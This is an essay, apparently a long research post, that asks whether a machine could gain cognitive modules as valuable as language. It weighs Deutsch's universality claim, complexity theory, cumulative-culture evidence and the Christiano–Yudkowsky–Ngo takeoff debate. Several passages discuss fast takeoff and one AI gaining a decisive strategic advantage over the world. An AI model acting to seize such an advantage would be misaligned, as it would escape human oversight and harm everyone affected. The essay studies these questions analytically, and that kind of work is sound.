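Accumulating knowledge requires more than passing it on. You can pass on a password, for example, but nobody builds anything on it.

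The table applies these tests to each candidate. Most of the entries are judgements about things nobody has built, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

| Candidate | Combines parts without limit | Serves many domains | Can be passed on | Lets knowledge accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for engineering or business strategy | Possibly, for designs and plans | No | Yes, as designs and plans | Within its own field |
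| Codic cortex | Yes, for programs | Partly, through the programs it helps to write | Yes, as programs | Yes, as software |
| Built-in scientific model, such as a weather simulation | No | No | Yes, between compatible machines | Within its own field |
| Module for making modules | Possibly, if new modules can use old ones | Yes, through what it makes | Yes, between compatible machines | Yes, if later modules build on earlier ones |
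| Concept of number, which people already have | Yes | Yes | Yes, by teaching | Yes |
| Much larger working memory | No, though it allows longer combinations | Yes | Poorly, to minds with less memory | Indirectly |
| Direct exchange of thoughts | Only if the thoughts already combine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the machines keep and revise what they receive |

Most of the proposals for dedicated machinery fail the test of serving many domains. A module that improved business strategy might be extremely profitable, but it wouldn't help with chemistry or music the way language does. Adding many such modules wouldn't obviously solve the problem. Yudkowsky himself doubts that a separate subsystem for each kind of problem could match the breadth of general deliberation, though he thinks an exceptional ability in an area such as learning or self-improvement would tend to raise a mind's other abilities.

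But a module can be specialised without being narrow. Barrett and Kurzban, whose definition Sotala adopts, give the example of the logical rule that lets us conclude "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The rule is specialised because it works only on statements of a particular form, but A and B can be about anything. Language is specialised in the same way. A new module with a comparable range would probably have to work on some very common form of information rather than on a subject such as engineering.

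The codic cortex comes closer to this than Bostrom's other examples because a program can describe almost any process, but a machine with this module would still have to understand the process. The module for making modules is the strongest of the new candidates but also the vaguest, because it is defined only by what it would produce, with no explanation of how it would work.

The tests measure how closely a module resembles language in these four properties, but a module could be as valuable as language for other reasons. Language is the only example we have of a gain that large, so there is little else to compare the candidates with.

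### Why it is hard to name such a module in advance

It may be unreasonable to expect anyone to propose a convincing candidate. Before language existed, an ape could not have described it to other apes, because the description would have required language. If an ape could have wished for a better way to communicate, it would probably have wished for more or louder alarm calls. Nothing in a list of calls would have suggested grammar, because grammar isn't another call.

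McCarthy's version of the chessboard puzzle is a small, exact example of the same difficulty. Someone who could think only in its logical language could state the puzzle but could not ask whether colouring the squares would help. We can see what that language lacks because we have a richer one. McCarthy shows that the colouring proof can be stated in a few lines of set theory, which is a more expressive mathematical language. If our own thinking has a similar gap, we have no richer language that would let us see it.

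Another difficulty is that if we understand a module completely, we may already be able to build it as a tool, and people would then share the benefit. If engineers could specify exactly what a codic cortex should detect, they could probably write an ordinary program that detected it and showed the results to human programmers. Similarly, a module for multiplying large numbers would once have seemed a remarkable addition to a mind, but now anyone can use a calculator.

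A tool outside the mind might still be less useful than the same machinery inside it. You have to know when to use a calculator and what to type, whereas you see a chair in front of you without deciding to look for one. A forecaster could use Sotala's weather simulation today, but couldn't perceive all of it at once. So a module we could fully specify might give a machine an advantage over people with the equivalent tool. The size of the advantage would depend on how often the difficulty is getting information into the mind rather than knowing what to do with it.

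People might also be able to build a module without being able to specify it. Nobody specified language before it evolved, and training could likewise give a machine a module that nobody had thought of. People might notice it only when the machine started solving problems they had not expected it to solve.

We therefore can't forecast what the module would be, and the candidates in the table are more likely to be illustrations than predictions. Such a module may still exist. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that one is possible, and that if it is, people would have had a 10% chance of describing it convincingly by now. Learning that nobody has done so should lower your estimate only from 50% to about 47%. Someone who thinks such a module should be fairly easy to recognise should lower their estimate much further.

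The difficulty of describing a new module isn't evidence for it either. People would have the same difficulty if there were nothing to describe, so anyone who thinks such modules are likely needs another reason, such as the history of language.

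## The view that human thought is already universal

The history of language supports the idea of new cognitive modules only if the same kind of advance can happen twice. It can't if human thought has already become universal, meaning that it can reach every possible idea. A machine might then think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have an idea that humans are incapable of having.

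Computers have crossed such a threshold. The physicist David Deutsch gave the example of washing machines in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*). Half a century ago, the electronics in a washing machine could only run a washing machine. Now it is cheaper to install a general-purpose chip and program it for the job. With enough memory and time, that chip could carry out any computation that the largest computer can. Deutsch thinks that human minds are universal too.

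### What a person with a pencil can compute

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. To add one to a row of tally marks, for example, it needs only two rules: if the square contains a mark, move right; if the square is blank, write a mark and stop. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape.

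As Bostrom acknowledged, a person with pencil and paper can follow these steps too. A machine mind is a computer running a program, and someone with a written copy of the program could carry it out by hand and get the same answers. It seems to follow that a machine can't work out anything that a person couldn't. One commenter in *Superintelligence 5* therefore wondered whether a quality superintelligence would differ from a speed superintelligence at all.

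The argument would fail if a machine could process information in some way that a Turing machine can't imitate. Deutsch thinks this is impossible. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that physical objects can compute in only one way and that every universal computer can perform the same computations. Even quantum computers can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute given enough time.

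### Deutsch's universal explainers

People can run a program by hand without understanding it. Deutsch's own, much stronger claim is about understanding. He holds that humans are universal explainers, meaning that we can create and understand any explanation that any mind could.

Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, defends this view against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack speed or memory, we can use computers, just as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. If we lack something that no amount of automation could supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

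Deutsch also considered new modules, which would be specialised machinery rather than extra speed or memory. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why machines couldn't be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch imagined someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, or for mathematical insight. That part would have affected the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals could supply the missing ability. By the same reasoning, if a machine had a module that we lacked, we could in principle build a copy and connect it to our own brains.

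This is a good argument that no module need be permanently out of our reach. But it doesn't show that we can do without a module until we acquire it, and Bostrom's claim was that gaining new modules would make us superintelligent. Deutsch thinks a surgeon with fine enough tools could in principle give a chimpanzee the ability to learn language, though he adds that the operation would be immoral. Even if he is right, chimpanzees who haven't had the operation still lack the advantages of language.

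Deutsch has better evidence in human history. Harris asked him to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work, and suggested that they would be permanently cut off from computing. Deutsch replied that humans were in something like this situation for almost all of their existence. He said they had the capacity for science but lived in cultures that prevented it from developing. If he is right, our ancestors went from stone tools to quantum theory without new cognitive machinery, as we would expect if the machinery they had was already universal.

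Patel objected that people's abilities differ in ways that culture doesn't seem to explain. The IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch answered that some unknown feature of the twins might lead different parents to treat them alike, and that genes can affect a mind's starting knowledge as well as its hardware. The twin studies are evidence against his view that IQ is just a kind of knowledge, but they are weaker evidence against universality, because one person could be slower than another at everything and still eventually be able to understand anything.

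Deutsch's view of chimpanzees raises a bigger problem for his argument. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has enough memory to hold a human-like mind. If he is right, chimpanzees have the hardware to understand quantum theory but can't do so because they lack the right program. So the fact that our brains are universal computers doesn't show that we are universal explainers. We would also need a reason to think that the human program, unlike the chimpanzee's, lacks nothing important.

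### Following a procedure and finding one

Another commenter in *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey a universal computer far faster than our physics seems to allow. The monkey might know it wanted unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The commenter expected to do better than the monkey, but not to get everything a person might want, because someone still has to work out what the computer should do.

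Deutsch agrees that this is the difficult part. When Pinker said that a universal machine would need an enormous amount of time and computing power to do everything people do, Deutsch replied that it would mainly lack knowledge. Once we have large enough computers, the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. The argument about pencil and paper shows that you could carry out a superintelligence's reasoning if someone gave you the program, but not that you could have come up with the program yourself.

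Being able to compute something in principle is also a very weak test of intelligence. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, shows this with an imaginary table. Suppose that two people need to exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. The table lists every possible conversation up to that length, along with the reply a particular person would give to each. A computer could hold up that person's end of any such conversation by looking up the replies. The table would be far too big to fit inside the observable universe, but it would still pass the test, because it is finite and the theory of what is computable in principle sets no limit on size.

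Even someone who has the right program needs time to run it. A small image-recognition network performs roughly a billion arithmetic steps to classify one picture. A person doing one step every ten seconds, without breaks, would need about 317 years. The result would be a number that stood for "dog", which the person could compute without ever seeing a dog in the picture.

People also make mistakes. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* who had once imitated a Turing machine in a class thought that even a massive team would find it hard. Another replied that people could allow for errors, even if they got 5% of the steps wrong. That is true, but it takes more time. If the mistakes were independent, doing each step 25 times and taking the majority answer would take about 7,900 years and give about a 96% chance of completing the billion steps without an error.

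### Better methods and faster machines

A computer can do the same billion steps in a second or less. If a superintelligence differed from us only in this way, Deutsch's remedy would work, because we could use computers too. But minds can also differ in the methods they use.

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. They call a method efficient if the number of steps is polynomial, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about *n*² steps. A method is inefficient if the number of steps is exponential, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles every time *n* goes up by one.

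The table compares a computer using a 2ⁿ method with a person working by pencil with an *n*² method for the same problem. The computer performs a billion steps a second, and the person one every ten seconds.

| Size of problem (*n*) | Computer, 2ⁿ steps | Person, *n*² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A millionth of a second | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 13 days | 7 hours |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 28 hours |

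A computer a thousand times faster would divide every time in the middle column by a thousand, but the largest problem would still take 40 billion years. The better method makes that problem feasible. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* observed that improvements in speed gradually shorten every task, while an improvement in method can suddenly make a particular task much quicker.

People already have this sort of advantage over some programs, as with the colouring of the chessboard. Aaronson's example is the problem of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. Anyone can see that it's impossible. But when researchers wrote the problem as a formula and gave it to the standard logic programs of the time, the programs tried one arrangement after another and would have needed an exponential number of steps to finish. A machine with a new module might solve our hardest problems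 as easily as we solve this one, while we had to work through the cases.

It is unclear how many of our problems are like this. Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers, and many of them would presumably be too hard even for a superintelligence. A module can't supply an efficient method where none exists. Complexity theorists have few proofs that a problem has no efficient method, because such proofs are extremely hard to find. The division between polynomial and exponential is also only a rough guide to what is practical, since a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless.

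Complexity theory suggests one way Deutsch could be half right. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could quickly find the factors of 1,591 if given only that number. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but can't be found efficiently, though nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP problem). Aaronson compares a world without such problems to one in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could compose one.

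Similarly, people might be able to understand every explanation a superintelligence gave them but be unable to come up with some of those explanations themselves in any realistic amount of time. We would then be better off than chimpanzees, because we could learn the explanations, but we would depend on the machine to teach us.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers and scientists think we couldn't understand certain explanations even with help. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. Such a mind couldn't learn the theory even with more time and better teachers. McGinn thinks humans may be cognitively closed to the correct theory of consciousness. On his view, there is a natural explanation of how brains produce experience, but it requires concepts our minds can't form.

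The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many kinds of maze, but not one where it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Chomsky thinks it would be surprising if humans, who are also biological creatures, had no limits of this kind. He argues that our abilities and limits have the same source. A child can learn a language from scattered examples because its mind is already structured to expect certain kinds of grammar, and the same structure makes other kinds very hard to learn. A mind with no built-in structure would not have these limits, but it would learn very little.

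Harris put an evolutionary version of this view to Deutsch. On this version, natural selection did not shape our intuitions to deal with the very small, the very large or the very fast, so any progress we make in understanding them is luck, and we have no reason to expect it to continue indefinitely.

Deutsch's charge that such limits would be supernatural seems too strong. McGinn says that consciousness has an explanation, but one we can't grasp. Rats can't grasp prime numbers either, and that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Deutsch could reply that rats don't explain anything, and that minds able to explain some things can explain everything, but this second claim is the point in dispute.

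Deutsch gave Patel a more persuasive answer when he said that anyone who claims something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this by proving that some mathematical questions can't be settled, and Deutsch accepts their proofs. But someone who merely suggests that consciousness, say, may be beyond us could say the same of any unsolved problem, including those that people later solved. Deutsch compares the suggestion to the idea that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago, which is also hard to disprove but which nobody has reason to believe.

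Deutsch is right that general suspicions of this kind have a poor record. Nothing in our ancestors' lives required them to understand quantum theory, but people came to understand it anyway by inventing mathematics that did what their intuitions couldn't. Chomsky does begin to explain why minds would have limits. But his explanation doesn't show where the limits of scientific understanding are, and inventions like writing and algebra may already have extended them a long way.

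We may not be able to tell whether our own thinking has such a limit. Deutsch asked Pinker to imagine that people in 1900 had built a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, and that it was incapable of thinking about uranium. It could have worked on steam, chemical reactions and sunlight, but it would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch used the example to argue against restricting what a creative machine can think about, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need. But the machine would also have made progress for a while and then stopped, with no way of knowing what it was missing. Deutsch believes that we aren't like this machine, because we can always form new concepts, but he told Patel that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

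### Whether a difference in cost can be a difference in kind

If Deutsch is right that we could eventually understand anything, a superintelligence would differ from us only in how much time and memory it needed. Aaronson argues that such a difference can be large enough to amount to a difference in kind, and that complexity theory deals mostly with differences of that size. One of his examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

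This doesn't apply to every large difference in computing time. Someone working by hand is enormously slower than a computer, but by a factor that stays roughly the same as the problem grows. A program that is efficient in the complexity-theory sense is therefore still efficient when a person runs it with a pencil. So Deutsch can fairly describe the 317 years as a matter of speed.

This is harder to say when a machine has a polynomial method and we have only an exponential one, because a faster computer wouldn't let us keep up as the problems grew. Deutsch would presumably say that the machine just has knowledge we lack and could share it with us. He may be right about any particular method, since anyone who hears the colouring argument can use it straight away. But an unrealised talent might be an ability to keep finding such methods where we would find none, and learning the methods one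 by one wouldn't give us that ability.

Deutsch admits that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve, such as finding the shortest route through a long enough list of cities (the travelling salesman problem). He regards this as a limit on time rather than on what we can compute, and says that nobody can understand universality without separating the two. The separation is essential in the theory of computation, but it matters less when we compare two minds that each have fifty years to work. If a problem would take one of them an afternoon and the other a trillion years, only the first can solve it in practice.

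Quantum computing, a field Deutsch founded, is a good test of which standard to use. Quantum computers can compute only what an ordinary computer could eventually compute, so by the standard he applies to minds they would be no advance. But they can solve some problems in polynomial time for which nobody knows a polynomial method on an ordinary computer, and that speedup is the main reason people want to build them.

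## The view that culture made humans dominant

Deutsch thinks that people had the capacity for science long before they had any science. If so, something other than better brains must explain how humans got from stone tools to physics. One answer is that early humans hadn't inherited enough knowledge. Each generation learns what the last one knew and adds a little, and after thousands of generations the total far exceeds what any one person could work out. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. If it explains why humans dominate other animals, then giving one machine a better module would not give it an advantage like the one humans have over apes.

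### Knowledge that no one person worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his evidence comes from capable people who lacked the cultural knowledge they needed to survive. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to make their own nardoo flour and ate plenty of it, but they grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha way of preparing it probably removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills didn't know the whole method, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

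Henrich's other well-known example is bitter manioc, an Amazonian root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a clever person who dropped the other steps would seem to have saved a lot of work. But they would be slowly poisoned, and the effects might not show for years. In this case, people do better by copying their elders faithfully than by working out their own method.

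These cases show that human groups know things that their cleverest members could not easily rediscover. Inferring the power of one brain from the achievements of the species is therefore risky. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the problem to an investment portfolio. If a portfolio returned 20% last year, the more of that return you credit to the shares, the less you can credit to the bonds. Likewise, the more we credit the moon landing to writing and a large population, the less we can credit it to better brains.

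The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar position from the history of growth. He debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in 2008, and in a post that year he described long periods of steady growth interrupted by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

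Farming and industry are good evidence for the culture view, because neither seems to have needed a new kind of brain. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that some genetic change helped prepare Britain for industry, but Yudkowsky treats this as a small caveat. Hanson expected another jump in growth, after which the economy would double in between a week and a month. He imagined it coming from software copies of human brains, which would need no module that humans lack and which firms could produce as fast as they could buy computers.

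Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. He argued that if numbers mattered most, ten chimpanzees should be able to replace a human thinker. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't imply that it is negligible. On the culture view, ten chimpanzees would not get much further than one because they can't build on one another's discoveries. This leaves open why they can't.

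### Children, apes and a puzzle box

Bostrom tried to separate the two explanations with his example of isolated hunter-gatherer bands. Katja Grace, who hosted the reading group that produced *Superintelligence 5*, doubted that this helps. If humans were unusual only in their ability to learn from one another, an isolated band would still have its ancestors' language and techniques, so we should expect it to be about as capable as it is. Bostrom acknowledges this inheritance in an endnote, but Grace argued that his evidence then fits both views equally well. She asked whether chimpanzees' performance on intellectual tasks might be more informative.

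For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

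The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tests right. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species scored between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, Esther Herrmann said the result contradicts the idea that bigger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking.

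That conclusion is a little too strong. The children were toddlers, while many of the apes were much more mature, and human brains grow a lot after the age of two. An adult human would easily beat a chimpanzee on the physical tests. Defenders of the culture view can say that adults have had years to learn from others, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from learning and how much from growth. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes.

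Lewis Dean and colleagues studied accumulation more directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better reward, and turning a dial released the best. Each stage depended on the one before, so a group could build on what its members had already found.

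After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four more had reached the middle one. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. The three- and four-year-old children had only two and a half hours, but five of their eight groups had at least two members who reached the last stage. Dean and colleagues saw children telling each other what to do, copying each other's actions and giving away some of their rewards. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins mostly worked independently of one another.

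The correlation fits the culture view well, but it doesn't prove that the help caused the success, since able children might also be better at attracting help. It also leaves a large role for modules, because the children could talk and the animals couldn't. Herrmann and colleagues attribute human culture to a set of social skills that only humans have and that appear early in childhood. By Barrett and Kurzban's loose definition, those skills sound very much like one or more modules.

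### What evolution was selecting for

The gap between apes and humans also affects what people expect from AI. Humans diverged from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and became much more capable. If a modest change in brains had that effect, a modest improvement to an AI system might also make it suddenly far more powerful.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers this the best argument for a sudden jump, but he thinks the analogy is weak. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argues that progress is usually gradual, because people can build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that version is usually almost as useful. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception he knows of. Chimpanzees seem to be another, since a chimpanzee is in some ways a slightly worse human but is almost useless for engineering.

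Christiano replies that a chimpanzee's success in leaving descendants depends very little on any talent for technology or science, so evolution did little to select for it. Natural selection also doesn't favor a trait because it will help a creature's distant descendants. And although shared knowledge gives a group of humans a huge advantage over a group of chimpanzees, selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. So there may have been simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, but that selection did little to favor. When conditions changed and those abilities began to help individuals leave more descendants, they could improve very quickly.

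A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a student who spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra for her research and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of her skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, even though her skill in physics, which she had been working on, rose smoothly.

AI developers work directly on usefulness, testing what each system can do and keeping the changes that make it more useful. If a simple change would help, they have every reason to make it at once, so missed improvements shouldn't accumulate. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* adds that the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thinks such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. Even his "slow" takeoff is fairly quick, since he means only that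 the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking why no other species has anything like human culture. The argument requires that selection didn't favour cultural skills even though simple changes could have produced them. Ngo gave a 45% chance that the main reason was this lack of selection, 40% that it was that these skills are not much use to an animal that falls well short of humans in other ways, and 15% that it was that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. He stressed that these figures were very rough.

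A calculation shows why culture might suddenly become useful. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the previous one, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth attempt. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. So a small improvement in copying, perhaps from a better memory, can make knowledge last much longer, which allows it to accumulate. Ngo takes this idea from experiments by Lewis and Laland. If he is right, even a process that selected for culture from the start might have shown a sharp jump. A commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the total number of teachable skills could rise smoothly.

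There is also some evidence that selection could have favoured culture earlier. Language requires a speaker willing to help and a listener who can trust the speaker, so it is hard for one individual to benefit from it before others do. But animals have evolved many other kinds of helpful behaviour, often starting among relatives. Ngo finds it odd that selection could overcome this difficulty in those cases but not for the beginnings of culture, if culture would have been even more useful.

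Ngo also doesn't assume that developers will notice every simple improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published their criticisms in *Perceptrons*. Training also determines most of the details of a modern system, in ways its developers don't fully understand. They may train it on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Those abilities would then be a byproduct of selection for something else, much as they were in evolution. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

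The commenter with the physics example thought this missed the point, because progress can be smooth without brilliant developers as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. Evolution never selected apes for usefulness. This reply is persuasive if usefulness today is a fair guide to usefulness later, but less so for a module that does nothing valuable until several parts are in place. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but treats the question as open.

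Christiano's argument is about how suddenly machines will improve, not how much. Even if he is completely right, developers could build a new module through a hundred small steps, each slightly more useful than the last, and the result might still be worth as much as language. His argument does make it much less likely that one machine would get the whole benefit before anyone noticed.

### Small changes in brains and large returns

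Yudkowsky gave an opposing account of human evolution five years before *Takeoff speeds*. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how our brains process information rather than in their size. Our brains do look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with no obviously new organ. But he argues that if size alone were enough, evolution could have produced humans far sooner, because selection can change an organ's size quickly.

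He also argues from the brain's energy use that better thinking continued to bring benefits. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is no longer worth much, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. But our ancestors' brains grew as they became better organised, so each improvement must have made further brainpower more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting gets cheaper, for example, people may spend more on it in total.

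This is good evidence that returns did not fall off steeply on the way to humans, but weaker evidence against the culture view, because culture could have produced the same pattern. The more a group knows, the more a child gains from a brain that can learn and remember it. Henrich explains much of the growth of the human brain this way.

Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that only one species reached human-level intelligence. There are millions of poisonous species, and none is far ahead of all the others. If each improvement in intelligence had been harder than the last, we would expect the leading species to slow down and others to start catching up. Chimpanzees would have had time to acquire a few words while our ancestors were slowly developing full grammar. They didn't, which suggests that the later steps were not much harder than the earlier ones.

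But a species that accumulates knowledge would also outpace its rivals, and might take over their land before they could catch up. So we can't tell from the fact that humans have no rivals whether brains or knowledge contributed more to their dominance. Christiano could accept everything Yudkowsky infers about brains and still deny that machines will repeat the pattern, because his argument concerns what happens when people select directly for usefulness.

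### A successor to the capacity for culture

Cats and dogs have lived in human homes for thousands of years and have picked up almost none of the culture around them. Culture can accumulate only among creatures whose brains allow them to learn enough from one another, so anyone who explains human success by culture still has to explain why humans can learn this way. The module view's best answer is that something in individual brains made cumulative culture possible, and that a new module could bring a comparable advantage.

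Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees with devices that transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He thinks they would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. Better communication can't spread an idea that no member of the group is able to have. But a human raised without any culture would not invent linear algebra either. Cognitive ability and culture work together, like the length and width that determine a field's area, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result is due to one of them. We can still ask what would happen if one of them increased.

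The best reply in defense of the culture view is that a species may gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once, because it either has the ability or doesn't, and humans already have it. Yudkowsky takes this more seriously than the similar claim that human thought is already fully general, but he doubts that humans have fully crossed the threshold. Compared with machines that copied complete skills from one to another, as Sotala suggested, humans might be 1% of the way past it rather than 99%.

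Machines that shared more of their knowledge than humans do would not be guaranteed a gain as large as the one humans got from culture. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a thousand minds that share 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, because only the thousand can build on earlier work. But a thousand minds that share everything might still lose to a hundred million that share 1%, so going from 1% to everything could help less than going from nothing to 1%.

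The printing press is some evidence against this pessimism. It only improved on the sharing that speech and writing already allowed, but the industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought greater returns than either of them had. Printing may not have contributed much to those returns, since there were other developments between Gutenberg and the steam engine. If it did, that suggests the successor to our capacity for culture might be another technology for sharing rather than a module inside a mind.

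### Machines that start with the human record

Large language models already acquire much of human culture by learning from what people have written, which no chimpanzee could do. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks this removes the main reason to expect another jump like the human one. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Human capabilities grew rapidly once culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. AI developers have never had to lose what a system learned in that way, so machines have no similar barrier to break through.

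Machines could still benefit greatly from culture. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so the success rate in the copying calculation would be practically 100%, and the chain need never break. The culture view is therefore not especially reassuring, because it implies that machines could pull far ahead of us just by accumulating knowledge faster, without any module that we lack.

The relationship would be different from ours with chimpanzees, though, because chimpanzees couldn't learn at all from the knowledge humans built up. People and machines can use the same libraries, and people can learn from what machines discover if the machines explain it and someone has time to read the explanation. A module comparable to language would matter most if it produced knowledge that people couldn't absorb even with an explanation and the time to read it. The culture view gives no reason to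 expect that, but it doesn't rule it out.

The written record also has gaps. Wills kept a diary at Cooper Creek, but anyone who followed it to prepare nardoo might have died as he did. Much practical knowledge exists only in what people do, and a machine would have to learn it by watching or by trial and error. Once it had caught up, it would have to add new knowledge, some of which takes a long time to collect however clever the collector is. One commenter in *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a drug whose effects appear only after years of use.

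It is also unclear how much a million extra researchers would add. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 5* estimated from four lists of important advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so vastly more scientists made roughly the same number of major discoveries. He blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb so much work. A physicist who had studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the cause was that the remaining problems get harder. Many people could do the first graphene experiments, but each one he published left only harder ones. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, and expects that a single AI running on more and more hardware would avoid the trouble. If he is right, machines could accumulate knowledge much faster than we have. But they would run into the same harder problems if the physicist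 is right, and a million copies of a mind like ours might then be a poor substitute for a better mind.

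## The view that the question is not well defined

We would have to say what makes a mind better, and by how much, before anyone could answer whether one better mind could do what a million ordinary ones can't. Bostrom's claim that a new set of modules, comparable to those for language, would make us superintelligent has the same problem. It isn't obvious what counts as a module, how anyone would measure a comparable advantage, or which humans to compare the machine with. Intelligence may not even lie on a single scale, and solving one of these problems would not solve the others.

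### What counts as a module

Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its function, but they think it is pointless to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular. Every system in the brain carries out some task, so on their definition every system could count as a module. They would rather ask what information a system accepts and what it does with it. An internet search engine, for example, has access to the whole internet but still does one specialised job.

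In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, the psychologists Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue that people should stop using the word "module" unless they say at what level they are describing the mind. You can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste, by the molecule that produces the taste, or by the physics of the particles in the molecule. All three descriptions may be correct, but it would be a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of the molecule. Pietraszewski and Wertz think researchers made a similar mistake about modules for nearly forty years. Fodor described the mind from the point of view of the "I" who sees and decides, and his modules are the parts that this "I" can't control or look into. Evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at that level there is no "I" for a mechanism to be sealed off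 from.

There is also no right answer to how many mechanisms a mind has. The digestive system is a mechanism, but so are the small intestine and the tiny projections that line it. Language could likewise be one module or separate modules for recognising speech sounds, storing words and combining them, each with parts of its own. So a "comparable" set of modules can't mean a similar number of them. It may also be unclear whether a machine has gained a new module or improved an old one.

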